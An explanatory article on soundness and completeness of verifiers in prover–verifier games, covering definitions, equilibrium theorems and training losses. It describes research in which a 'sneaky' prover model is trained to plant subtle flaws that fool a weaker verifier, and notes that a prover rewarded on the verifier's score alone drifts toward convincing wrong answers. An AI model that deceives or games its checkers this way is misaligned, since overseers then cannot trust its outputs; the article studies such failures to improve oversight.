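# Soundness and completeness of verifiers in prover–verifier games

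## What are the two ways a verifier can be wrong?

A prover–verifier game is a machine learning method in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions to problems and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether each solution is correct. The verifier can be wrong by accepting an incorrect solution, which is a failure of soundness, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a failure of completeness. Researchers study the game because AI systems now produce work that the people and programs checking it could not have produced themselves, and it is hard to rely on such a check without knowing how often it makes each kind of error.

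*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced the game in a simple form, with yes-or-no questions. The prover always argued for "yes", even when the correct answer was "no", while the verifier was rewarded for answering correctly. In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of a spot, and the verifier looked there and answered "yes" only if it found a plus. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch available, and the verifier rejected it.

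Three years later, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to language models and grade-school maths. In this version the answer is a number, and the prover has to find it as well as argue for it.

### The players and their rewards

OpenAI's prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover was pretrained with roughly a thousand times as much compute as the verifier.

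The same model plays a helpful prover and a sneaky one, receiving the problem and instructions for its role. In the helpful role, it is told to explain every step in detail. In the sneaky role, it is also told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. This request is presented as a study aid, with a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The verifier sees the problem and the solution, but not the role or the true answer, and returns a convincingness score. A separate grading program compares the solution's answer with the true answer.

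Training rewards the verifier for scoring right solutions above wrong ones. Both provers get the most reward when the verifier scores their solutions highly, but the helpful prover's solution must be right and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The helpful prover can still make mistakes, and the sneaky prover can reach the right answer by accident and lose reward for it. A sneaky prover more or less has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably, so *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its sneaky prover the true answer at the start.

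The grader checks only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as right. A verifier that rejects such a solution is counted as making a mistake.

### Shawna's father

OpenAI published a problem with solutions from both prover roles. The task is to find the age of Shawna's father, given that Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45, which is the answer in the helpful prover's solutions.

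After the first round of training (a round is one cycle of training the verifier and then training the prover against it), the sneaky prover answered 36. Its solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 and sets up the right multiplication for her father's age, but gives 5 × 9 as 36. After the third round, the sneaky prover answered 75. Its solution correctly repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, but then computes Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, using the 5 that should only be used for her father's age. The remaining step, 5 × 15 = 75, is correct arithmetic.

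These two flaws call for different kinds of checking. The first solution contains a false equation, which anyone with a calculator could find without reading the problem. Every equation in the second solution is true, so a checker can find the flaw only by going back to the problem and asking where the five came from. Two samples that a company picked for a web page are not enough to measure anything, but they show how a verifier might handle one kind of error well and miss the other entirely.

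### Four outcomes, five rates

Suppose the verifier must either accept or reject each solution. Each solution is either right or wrong, so there are four possible cases.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution (45) | correct acceptance | false rejection: a failure of completeness |
| Wrong solution (36 or 75) | false acceptance: a failure of soundness | correct rejection |

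Suppose a verifier checks 100 right solutions and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | share of right solutions that the verifier rejects | 10/100 = 10% |
| Recall | share of right solutions that it accepts | 90/100 = 90% |
| False acceptance rate | share of wrong solutions that it accepts | 20/100 = 20% |
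| Specificity | share of wrong solutions that it rejects | 80/100 = 80% |
| Precision | share of accepted solutions that are right | 90/110 ≈ 82% |

Recall and the false rejection rate always add up to 100%, and so do specificity and the false acceptance rate, so the first four rows hold only two facts about the verifier. Precision is a different sort of number, since it also depends on how many right solutions there were to begin with. If *p* is the share of right solutions in the pool, then

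precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false acceptance rate).

If the same verifier checks a pool of 1,000 solutions of which only 100 are right, it accepts 90 of the right ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. The verifier has not changed, but its precision is now 90/270, or about 33%, so two out of every three solutions it accepts are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading. The verifier's accuracy on this pool is 81%, but a verifier that rejected every solution without reading it would score 90%.

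This matters when reading the literature because papers use "soundness" for different rates. Anil and colleagues link it to precision. Kirchner and colleagues link it to the false positive rate (another name for the false acceptance rate), and they link completeness partly to recall. The two readings of soundness agree for a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution. Otherwise they differ, as in the drop from 82% to 33%.

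The verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game produces a score, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates are defined only once someone picks a threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold can lower the false acceptance rate but never raise it, and can raise the false rejection rate but never lower it. Either rate therefore gives very little information without the other.

A verifier's false acceptance rate also depends on who wrote the wrong solutions. A verifier could easily catch most of a helpful prover's mistakes while accepting most of the solutions in which a sneaky prover has planted a flaw.

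### Where the words come from

Prover–verifier games take soundness and completeness from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). They contrasted a proof in a book with a proof that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt with questions. In both cases, it should be possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one, and the proof should be easy to check however long it took to find. They numbered the first two conditions in their definition but did not name them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson call them completeness and soundness in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (preliminary version 1986).

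In a popular account, *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2025) explains that completeness requires only that some prover strategy gets true claims accepted, while soundness requires that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted.

Goldreich's running example is the claim that a system of equations has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. A prover who knows a solution sends it to the verifier, who substitutes the numbers and checks each equation. A prover might send the wrong numbers for a solvable system and be rejected. That does not count against completeness, because a prover who sent a correct solution would have succeeded. If the system has no solution, no list of numbers will pass, whoever sends it.

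Another of his examples uses randomness. A prover claims that two systems of equations are different, meaning that one can't be turned into the other by renaming the unknowns and reordering the equations. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its names and order, and asks the prover which one it started from. If the systems differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and has a one in two chance of being right. Twenty repetitions cut the chance of fooling the verifier to about one in a million. The argument doesn't depend on what the prover is like, which is why it can prove a statement about every possible prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)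 builds a benchmark for AI agents on protocols of this kind, with the chance of a false acceptance kept to at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

There is no such argument for a verifier trained on examples. It is a neural network, and running it again on the same solution adds no new evidence, so researchers have to test it by attacking it. Soundness must hold against every prover, so a single prover that gets wrong solutions accepted refutes it, while no number of failed attacks rules out a successful one. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same family of models, and their experiments cover a limited set of attacks, which they describe as far from complete. Completeness requires only one prover whose right solutions the verifier reliably accepts, and a prover whose right solutions keep failing may simply explain badly. Sampling error aside, a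 measured false acceptance rate is therefore a lower bound on what the worst prover could achieve, and a measured false rejection rate is an upper bound on what the best prover would face.

Rejection also means less than acceptance does. The definition in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) does not require the prover to convince the verifier that a false statement is false. A rejection means only that the solution was not shown to be right, and it may still be right.

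### What each error costs

People use a weak checker on a strong model's solutions only when no better checker is available, or when the better ones are too slow and expensive to check everything. When the weak checker accepts a wrong solution, whoever receives it sees it marked as correct and is probably no better able to notice the mistake.

Accepting wrong solutions is a worse problem in training, because the verifier's score is part of the prover's reward and training pushes the prover to find any kind of wrong solution that scores well. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by dropping the roles and rewarding a prover for the score alone. They kept training in each round until fewer than one in five of its answers was right. Even if a verifier passes only 1% of ordinary mistakes, a prover trained this way could end up writing almost nothing but mistakes of that kind. *Probabilistic Proof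 Systems* (Goldreich, 2008), an earlier and more technical primer, describes soundness as the verifier's ability to protect itself. Goldreich adds that if the verifier trusted the prover, it would need no proof.

A false rejection discards a correct solution, though often the prover can explain it again or a person with more time can check it. These errors still matter, because a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. Even a verifier that rejects only what it struggles to follow will discard the correct solutions that weaker models can't produce, which are the reason for using a strong model.

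Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse the trade-off between the two errors when a person questions a language model step by step and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one because the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. In an invented example, a false claim passes each check half the time and a true claim passes 98% of the time. About 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones then pass five checks, while about 0.1% and 82% pass ten. Whether the second five checks are worth making depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

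Trading one kind of error for the other helps only if the verifier can tell right from wrong to some degree. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one language model questions another, notes that a verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones in the same domain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers nearly disappeared, and the verdicts were close to chance. Moving the threshold of such a verifier only swaps one error for the other. To improve, the verifier needs either more knowledge or solutions that are easier to check.

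## What exactly do soundness and completeness mean in these studies?

Researchers have adapted completeness and soundness to prover–verifier games in different ways. A verifier that gives the same verdicts on the same solutions can be complete under one paper's definition but not under another's.

### Four sets of definitions

Anil and colleagues stay closest to the original definitions. Their verifier answers yes-or-no questions, and they want it to have two properties. The first, which they call the possibility of perfect recall, means that some prover can help the verifier say "yes" to every question where "yes" is correct. The second, the guarantee of perfect precision, means that no prover can get the verifier to say "yes" where "no" is correct.

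Kirchner and colleagues had to change the definitions because their verifier judges solutions instead of questions. A yes-or-no question has one correct answer, so a prover that always argues for "yes" helps on some questions and misleads on the rest. A maths problem has both right and wrong solutions, and someone has to tell the prover which kind to write, which is why this version of the game needs a helpful role and a sneaky one. Write π(x) for the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) for the score that the verifier gives a solution z, from 0 to 1. The conditions are then:

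- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same model family and every problem x, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to one model family because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and architecture, trained with certain algorithms. They therefore only need a verifier that can resist the kind of model they plan to ask for answers. Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier's rule to keep working against provers more capable than the one it had trained with.

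No trained network is likely to meet these conditions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues use a weaker version, which they state in two different ways. In their introduction, they say the helpful prover should solve a high share of the problems. The verifier should have high recall on the helpful prover's solutions and a low false positive rate on wrong solutions that a prover finds with limited training. When they restate this next to the formal definitions, they leave out recall. They say only that the helpful prover should usually be right and that the verifier should withstand a limited set of attacks whose solutions are fairly close to an honest prover's. A verifier that rejected a large share of correct solutions could satisfy this second statement.

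Kim and Lee have a different objection to the completeness condition, which is that it includes the prover's accuracy. Suppose a prover solves 600 of 1,000 problems, and the verifier accepts exactly those 600 solutions. The verifier has made no mistakes, yet under Kirchner and colleagues' definition completeness fails on 400 problems. It would also fail on 400 problems if the prover had solved all 1,000 and the verifier had rejected 400 correct solutions. Kim and Lee call the mixture unnatural, since a model can realistically get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the others. They separate the conditions as follows:

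- Correctness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct.
- Completeness: for every problem x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every wrong solution z, v(x, z) = 0.

Completeness now means a false rejection rate of zero on this prover's solutions. A prover that is always wrong satisfies this trivially, because it produces no correct solutions to reject, so the condition is informative only alongside the prover's accuracy. Soundness no longer depends on a class of provers and covers every possible wrong solution.

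Kim and Lee then remove correctness from the game. They train a solver beforehand to find the answer, and the prover, which they call a translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator should be faithful, meaning it keeps the solver's answer, right or wrong.

All of these definitions leave no room for error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, go back to the classical theory and allow some. Their verifier exchanges messages with a prover and decides whether a claim is true, for instance the claim that a program meets its specification. The two form a valid proof system if there are error levels *c* and *s*, with *c* + *s* < 1, that satisfy these conditions:

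- Completeness: when the verifier interacts with this prover, it accepts every true claim with probability at least 1 − *c*.
- Soundness: whichever prover the verifier interacts with, it accepts no false claim with probability above *s*.

The limit is 1 because a verifier can reach that sum without reading anything. If it accepts 70% of claims at random, it rejects 30% of the true ones and accepts 70% of the false ones, so its error rates add up to 1. Any other percentage gives the same sum. A sum below 1 means the verifier accepts every true claim with a higher probability than any false one.

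This is a weak requirement for a single verdict, but repeating the check can make the result more reliable if the verifier makes fresh random choices each time, as in Goldreich's example of the scrambled equations.

The error levels also have to hold for every claim, including rare ones. Zhang and colleagues ask whether each earlier guarantee limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only limits the average error over a distribution of tasks. *Trust but Verify*, where both players are ordinary language models, claims no formal guarantee. It tests only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

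### Who moves first

The game is meant to produce a complete and sound protocol by having two players each pursue their own reward. Whether it does depends on the game's equilibria, the states in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy here is a full set of network weights, which determines what the player does on every possible question.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players see the question. For each version, they worked out whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium and whether the converse holds.

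| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both players at once, question | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
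| Question, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Question, both players at once | no | no | trivial verifier |

In half of these games, the verifier sees the question before it commits to a strategy. It can then commit to always saying "yes" if the correct answer is "yes", and to always saying "no" otherwise. This lets it avoid ever being wrong without learning anything about checking.

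Flood-the-zone happens when the prover commits first and the verifier adapts to it. In Anil and colleagues' example, the verifier must decide whether a bit is 1, and it sees only the prover's message. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An honest prover sends the bit, while an unhelpful one always sends the same meaningless symbol. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes".

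If the prover commits to honesty, the verifier learns to trust it and gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover commits to the meaningless symbol, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of one half each time, which makes the prover's loss −log₂(1/2) = 1. The prover therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing. The average probability of "yes" is one half in both cases, but the losses differ because a confident "no" raises the prover's loss far more than a confident "yes" lowers it. Anil and colleagues took the name from a disinformation strategy of putting out so much material that people can no longer tell what is true.

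When both players commit to their strategies simultaneously, every good protocol is an equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send informative ones, and the verifier then has no reason to start reading them. This is called a coordination problem because neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

These failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule before the prover moves and before seeing the question. The prover will then exploit any loophole in the rule, but it will also supply good proofs if the rule rewards them. The result is a verifier-leading equilibrium, known in game theory as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier's rule is the best one available given that the prover will respond optimally to it.

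Anil and colleagues define the problem so that the verifier can choose at least one complete and sound rule, and the proof depends on this assumption. Such a rule has zero loss and any other rule has a positive loss, so a verifier that leads will choose a complete and sound one.

Finding a verifier-leading equilibrium directly requires calculating how the prover would respond to each small change in the verifier, which often takes too much computation. Anil and colleagues instead trained for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, then froze the verifier and attacked it to see whether it would also be robust as a leader.

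### From one sneaky prover to all of them

The verifier also leads in Kirchner and colleagues' game. By their Theorem 1, the counterpart of Anil and colleagues' result, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

Kirchner and colleagues assume that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. They also assume that every problem has some chance of coming up and has at least one right and one wrong solution. The verifier's loss is zero only if it scores right solutions 1 and wrong ones 0. A prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, whatever the verifier's scores. Among solutions that fit its role, it gets a higher reward for those the verifier scores higher.

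One direction of the proof shows that a complete and sound pair forms an equilibrium with a sneaky prover that submits any wrong solution. No player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover's solution is correct and already gets the full score. The sneaky prover's solution scores 0, but so would any other wrong solution, and a correct one would leave it worse off. The verifier's loss is already zero.

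The other direction is more useful for training, because it starts from an equilibrium and derives the two properties.

1. At the equilibrium, the verifier's loss is zero.
2. The helpful prover is right on every problem. If it were wrong on one, it could submit a right solution there and earn more.
3. The verifier gives all of these solutions a score of 1, since any lower score would add to its loss. Together with step 2, this is completeness.
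4. Every wrong solution scores 0. Suppose that some wrong solution scored more. The sneaky prover earns most by submitting the wrong solution with the highest score, so its own solution to that problem would score at least as much. The verifier would then have a positive loss, which contradicts step 1. This is soundness.

Step 4 extends a result about one sneaky prover to all provers. For each problem, the sneaky prover submits the wrong solution that the verifier scores highest. In the problem about Shawna's father, suppose the verifier gives the solution ending in 36 a score of 0.1 and the one ending in 75 a score of 0.6. Of these two, the sneaky prover would submit the one ending in 75. If the highest-scoring wrong solution it can find scores 0, then all other wrong solutions score 0 too, including those that only some other prover would have written.

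In practice, a sneaky prover is a language model with limited training, so it hasn't compared all the wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that such models cover only some of the rules the theorem allows. If the prover never comes across the solution ending in 75, the verifier can have zero loss on every solution it is given and still accept that one when another prover writes it.

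Step 1 is also open to doubt. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the verifier has zero loss, but this is possible only if some rule it can implement achieves zero loss. For example, a verifier might be so weak that it has to give every solution the same score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its best choice is 0.5. The helpful prover then does best by being right and the sneaky prover by being wrong, and no player can gain by changing strategy. This is a verifier-leading equilibrium, but the verifier is neither complete nor sound.

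Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for their own game, in which an equilibrium corresponds to a translator that is both faithful and checkable. Their proof also has to cover the case where the solver is wrong. The faithful translator then has to defend a wrong answer, so both translators are trying to fool the verifier. Kim and Lee also identify a perfect classifier of right and wrong solutions as the verifier that makes a loss of zero possible.

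The theorems assume that the verifier can be a perfect classifier, which is a strong assumption. In grade-school maths, where a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, such a verifier could find the answer by testing one number after another, and would hardly need a prover. The theorems would still hold for a less capable verifier with a rule that accepts at least one correct solution to each problem and no incorrect ones, even if it rejects most correct solutions as unclear. Experiments are needed to test whether a small language model can learn such a rule.

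Theories about human verifiers rest on a similar assumption. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantees in their earlier work assumed an idealised "Effective Verifier" and independent rounds of questioning. *Trust but Verify* describes this verifier as able to confirm valid responses and find errors before fatigue sets in.

### When the verifier may make some mistakes

The theorems so far are about verifiers that never accept anything wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day give a reason to relax this requirement. A verifier with no soundness error can handle only claims in the class NP, which are those with a short certificate that it can check directly, such as the solution to a system of equations. Interactive proofs can handle more claims because they allow a small chance that the verifier accepts a false one. Allowing a completeness error, by contrast, does not enlarge the set of claims that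 a verifier can check.

However, Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that, with some soundness error, a verifier-leading equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

To show that it isn't necessary, they use the claim that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. The prover sees the number and sends a message, which is also a number from 0 to 3. It has three strategies:

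- The honest strategy sends 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one.
- The bluffing strategy does the same, except that it sends 2 when the number is 2.
- The literal strategy sends the number itself.

The verifier goes by the message alone and picks at random among three rules, with probabilities of its own choosing. One rule accepts the messages 1 and 2, another accepts 0 and 1, and the last accepts everything. (These names are not in the paper, and its table misprints the honest strategy, though the formula beside it is right.)

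Suppose that the verifier uses the rule for 1 and 2 with probability 5/8 and the rule for 0 and 1 with probability 3/8. It then always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts 3. With the honest prover it accepts every odd number, so the completeness error is 0. The best that any of the three strategies can do for an even number is to send 2, so the soundness error is 5/8. The sum is below 1 and the system is valid. (It matters that the prover has only these strategies, because sending 1 for an even number would always work.)

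The honest prover can nevertheless do better by bluffing. When the number is 2, the verifier accepts with probability 3/8 if the prover is honest and 5/8 if it bluffs. The two strategies do equally well on all other numbers. If 0, 1 and 2 each come up with probability *a*, the prover's loss from honesty is 2*a* log(8/3) = *a* log(64/9). Bluffing reduces it to *a* log(8/3) + *a* log(8/5) = *a* log(64/15), so the valid system is not an equilibrium. A prover gains nothing from defending false claims if the verifier never accepts them, but if the verifier sometimes does, a prover that exploits this can do better than an honest one.

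Their argument that an equilibrium isn't sufficient for validity contains a mistake. They describe an equilibrium in which the prover uses the literal strategy, but bluffing is always at least as good. The two strategies send the same messages for 0, 1 and 2. For 3, bluffing sends 1, which every rule accepts, while the literal strategy sends 3, which only the rule that accepts everything accepts. The prover would therefore switch to bluffing unless the verifier always used that rule, which would make the verifier's loss infinite. Solving the game again gives an equilibrium in which the verifier uses each of the other two rules half the time. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so this equilibrium is a valid system.

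A different example shows that the proposition is still true. It has four claims, of which only C is true, and three rules that the verifier can mix. The rules depend only on the claim, so the prover's messages make no difference.

| Claim | How often it comes up | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 7/16 | reject | accept | reject |
| B (false) | 7/16 | accept | reject | reject |
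| C (true) | 1/16 | accept | accept | reject |
| D (false) | 1/16 | reject | reject | accept |

An equal mix of rules 1 and 2 always accepts C, accepts A and B half the time, and never accepts D. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so a valid system exists. But the verifier in Anil and colleagues' game minimises its average loss, and A and B make up seven eighths of the cases. Rule 3 is right about both, so the verifier does best by using rule 3 with probability 3/4 and the other two with probability 1/8 each. This lowers its average loss from 0.875 to about 0.42 (with logarithms to base 2). But the verifier then accepts the true claim C only a quarter of the time and the false claim D three quarters of the time, so both errors are 3/4 and the system is not valid.

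Hammond and Adam-Day fix the problem by basing both players' losses on the worst case. Here *c* is the verifier's error on the true claim it handles worst, and *s* is its error on the false claim it handles worst, however rare those claims are. The verifier minimises *c* + *s*. The prover minimises *c* − *s*, so it does best when the verifier accepts both true and false claims. In the example with four claims, *c* + *s* is 1/2 for the equal mix of rules 1 and 2 and 3/2 for the mix dominated by rule 3, so the verifier now chooses the equal mix. Their Theorem 8 states that if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this new game.

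Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerance for approximate equilibrium wide enough to include any verifier with an error sum below 1. If the best possible sum is 0.1, a verifier with a sum of 0.95 still qualifies. The theorem mostly restates the definition of validity in game terms, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a verifier close to the best one.

They point out two further difficulties. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a sample of cases, which can be very different from the worst-case loss, and verifier-leading equilibria are hard to find. They suggest, among other things, adding an adversary that searches for the claims on which the verifier does worst, though they did not use one in their own experiments.

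### Verifiers designed by hand

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing the verifier themselves. Amit and colleagues did this for self-proving models, where the verifier is a fixed program and only the prover learns. Zhang and colleagues describe the verifier as querying the trained model about each answer it produces. Soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's ability to convince the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs. Researchers can therefore prove in advance that false acceptance is low, and they need a test set only to measure how often the model convinces the verifier.

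Shu and colleagues use such verifiers to test AI agents. In each of their benchmark's 100 tasks, an agent has to convince a verifier of a true claim by following a set protocol. The protocols have a completeness error of at most one in ten billion, and the chance of a false acceptance is also very small. Before adding a task, they check that the verifier accepts a reference solution and rejects some invalid proofs. When an agent fails, a verifier error is therefore very unlikely to be the cause.

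Agents often fail tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed an average of 62 out of 100 over three runs, including 21 of the 40 that take several rounds of interaction. In the run whose failures Shu and colleagues analysed, it had found the right method in 8 of the multi-round tasks it failed. The pass rate measures the prover's skill, which Kim and Lee wanted to keep separate from completeness. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, the failures would count against completeness.

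Researchers can design a verifier by hand only when they can state exactly what makes a claim true. Shu and colleagues' tasks include graph problems and proofs in formal languages such as Lean, for which this is feasible. Hammond and Adam-Day are interested in programming tasks whose descriptions are impractical to formalize, and Kirchner and colleagues want a verifier that can follow an explanation in ordinary English. For work like this, the verifier has to learn what to accept, and researchers have to measure both its soundness and completeness errors.

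## How does training push on each error?

In each round of Kirchner and colleagues' procedure, checkability training, training the verifier should reduce both kinds of error. Training the prover then makes the verifier less likely to reject correct solutions from the helpful role, but more likely to accept incorrect ones from the sneaky role.

### One round of checkability training

The problems come from GSM, a public set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to keep a shortage of data from limiting training. Some of the generated answers may be wrong, which would train the verifier to reject right solutions and accept wrong ones. In a preliminary check, however, verifiers trained on synthetic problems were about as accurate as those trained on real ones.

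They split the problems at random into two equal halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Without this split, the verifier could memorise answers to the problems on which the prover later tries to fool it. A round then has four steps:

1. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems. At first these all come from the untrained prover, which gets a prompt with a few worked examples. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of them, so the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Half of each prover's contribution is right and half is wrong.
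2. Label each solution by its final answer and train a verifier on the labels.
3. Train a prover on the other half of the problems by reinforcement learning. A random draw assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. A small penalty keeps the prover close to its starting point.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful role's right ones. (Some runs instead stopped after a fixed number of steps.) The new prover's solutions then go into the next verifier's training data.

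Both models restart from their original weights each round, and each verifier gets the same amount of training. Only the verifier's data change, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the solutions it trained on are probably the reason.

Training pushes against false acceptance by using old sneaky solutions, which return in step 1 and get the label "wrong" in step 2. If a verifier gave a high score to the solution that puts Shawna's father at 36, the next verifier trains on solutions like it and learns to score them below right ones. Training pushes against false rejection by using the right solutions in the same data, including those that earlier helpful provers wrote. Labels depend on the answer, not the prover's role, so a helpful prover's mistake returns as a wrong solution, and a sneaky solution that accidentally reaches the right answer, 45, returns as a right one.

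The verifier trains on attacks that worked against earlier verifiers, but then faces a prover trained to find attacks that work against the current one.

How much weight to give old attacks is a matter of judgement. Kirchner and colleagues give all previous rounds an equal share of the data. Kim and Lee double the weight with each round, so in a four-round mixture the newest round supplies 8/15 of the data (53%) and the oldest 1/15 (7%). Doubling concentrates training on the latest attacks, but a verifier that starts from scratch must also relearn the old ones from few examples. Kirchner and colleagues tuned their mixture for one verifier size by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds, so an increase at that size is partly a result of that selection.

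The balance of right and wrong solutions in the training data also matters. Hammond and Adam-Day saw the effect of an imbalance when they trained GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a program met its specification, fine-tuning it only on its own past verdicts that were correct. Suppose such a verifier accepts 20% of programs at random. Given 100 right programs and 100 wrong ones, it correctly accepts 20 and correctly rejects 80. The next version then trains mostly on rejections and will probably accept even fewer programs.

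In their experiments, this further lowered an already low acceptance rate, both for a verifier working alone and for one judging a debate between two provers. Replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in some examples greatly reduced the problem. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers avoid it because half of their training solutions are correct, regardless of how the previous verifier scored them.

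### A loss that ranks solutions but sets no threshold

The verifier in the theory gives each solution a score from 0 to 1. The verifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained gives a score *V* that can be any number, and it learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If z⁺ is a right solution to problem x and z⁻ is a wrong one, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

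(The paper omits the minus sign that this loss needs if training is to minimise it.) A pair of solutions that are both right or both wrong does not contribute to the verifier's training.

Suppose the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The difference is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13 with natural logarithms. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 2.13. In both cases, training pushes the right solution's score up and the wrong one's down equally hard, but the push is about seven times as strong when the order is wrong. The verifier therefore learns most when a wrong solution outscores a right one, as a successful sneaky prover's solutions do.

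The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101 and 99 give the same loss as 1 and −1. It has this property because it is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking things by pairwise comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score from a model trained this way must be calibrated before it can be read as the probability that the response is correct.

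A verifier can therefore rank every pair correctly and still have no threshold that separates right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose it scores the right solution to an easy problem 3 and the wrong one 1, but scores the right solution to a hard problem 0 and the wrong one −2. Any threshold that accepts the right solution to the hard problem also accepts the wrong solution to the easy one.

| Accept scores above | Solutions accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
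|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | easy right | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | easy right, easy wrong | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | easy right, easy wrong, hard right | 50% | 0% |

The loss never compares the wrong solution to the easy problem with the right solution to the hard one. Because the wrong solution scores higher, no threshold brings both error rates to zero.

Kirchner and colleagues add a second term to the loss, λV², which penalises scores far from zero. They note that without it, adding a constant to all the scores for one problem would not change the loss. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes the same ambiguity by requiring all scores to add up to zero.

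In the example, the penalty favours moving both pairs to 1 and −1, where a threshold of zero would separate right solutions from wrong ones. But the verifier must learn this shift from the training problems, and the shift isn't guaranteed to carry over to new problems or to a new prover's solutions. The penalty centres the scores but doesn't determine how many wrong solutions will score above that centre.

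The stopping rule in step 4 also uses no threshold. It compares two average scores, which alone don't determine either error rate. Suppose every sneaky wrong solution scores 1, while half of the helpful right solutions score 3 and the other half score −1. The averages are equal, so the sneaky prover has succeeded. With a threshold of zero, the verifier accepts all of the wrong solutions and rejects half of the right ones. Raising the threshold to 2 makes it reject all of the wrong solutions, but it still rejects half of the right ones.

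Kim and Lee train their verifier on single solutions instead, with the standard cross-entropy loss. The verifier outputs a probability *v* that the solution is right, and the loss is −log *v* for a right solution and −log(1 − *v*) for a wrong one. A natural threshold is 0.5, above which a solution is more likely right than wrong by the verifier's estimate.

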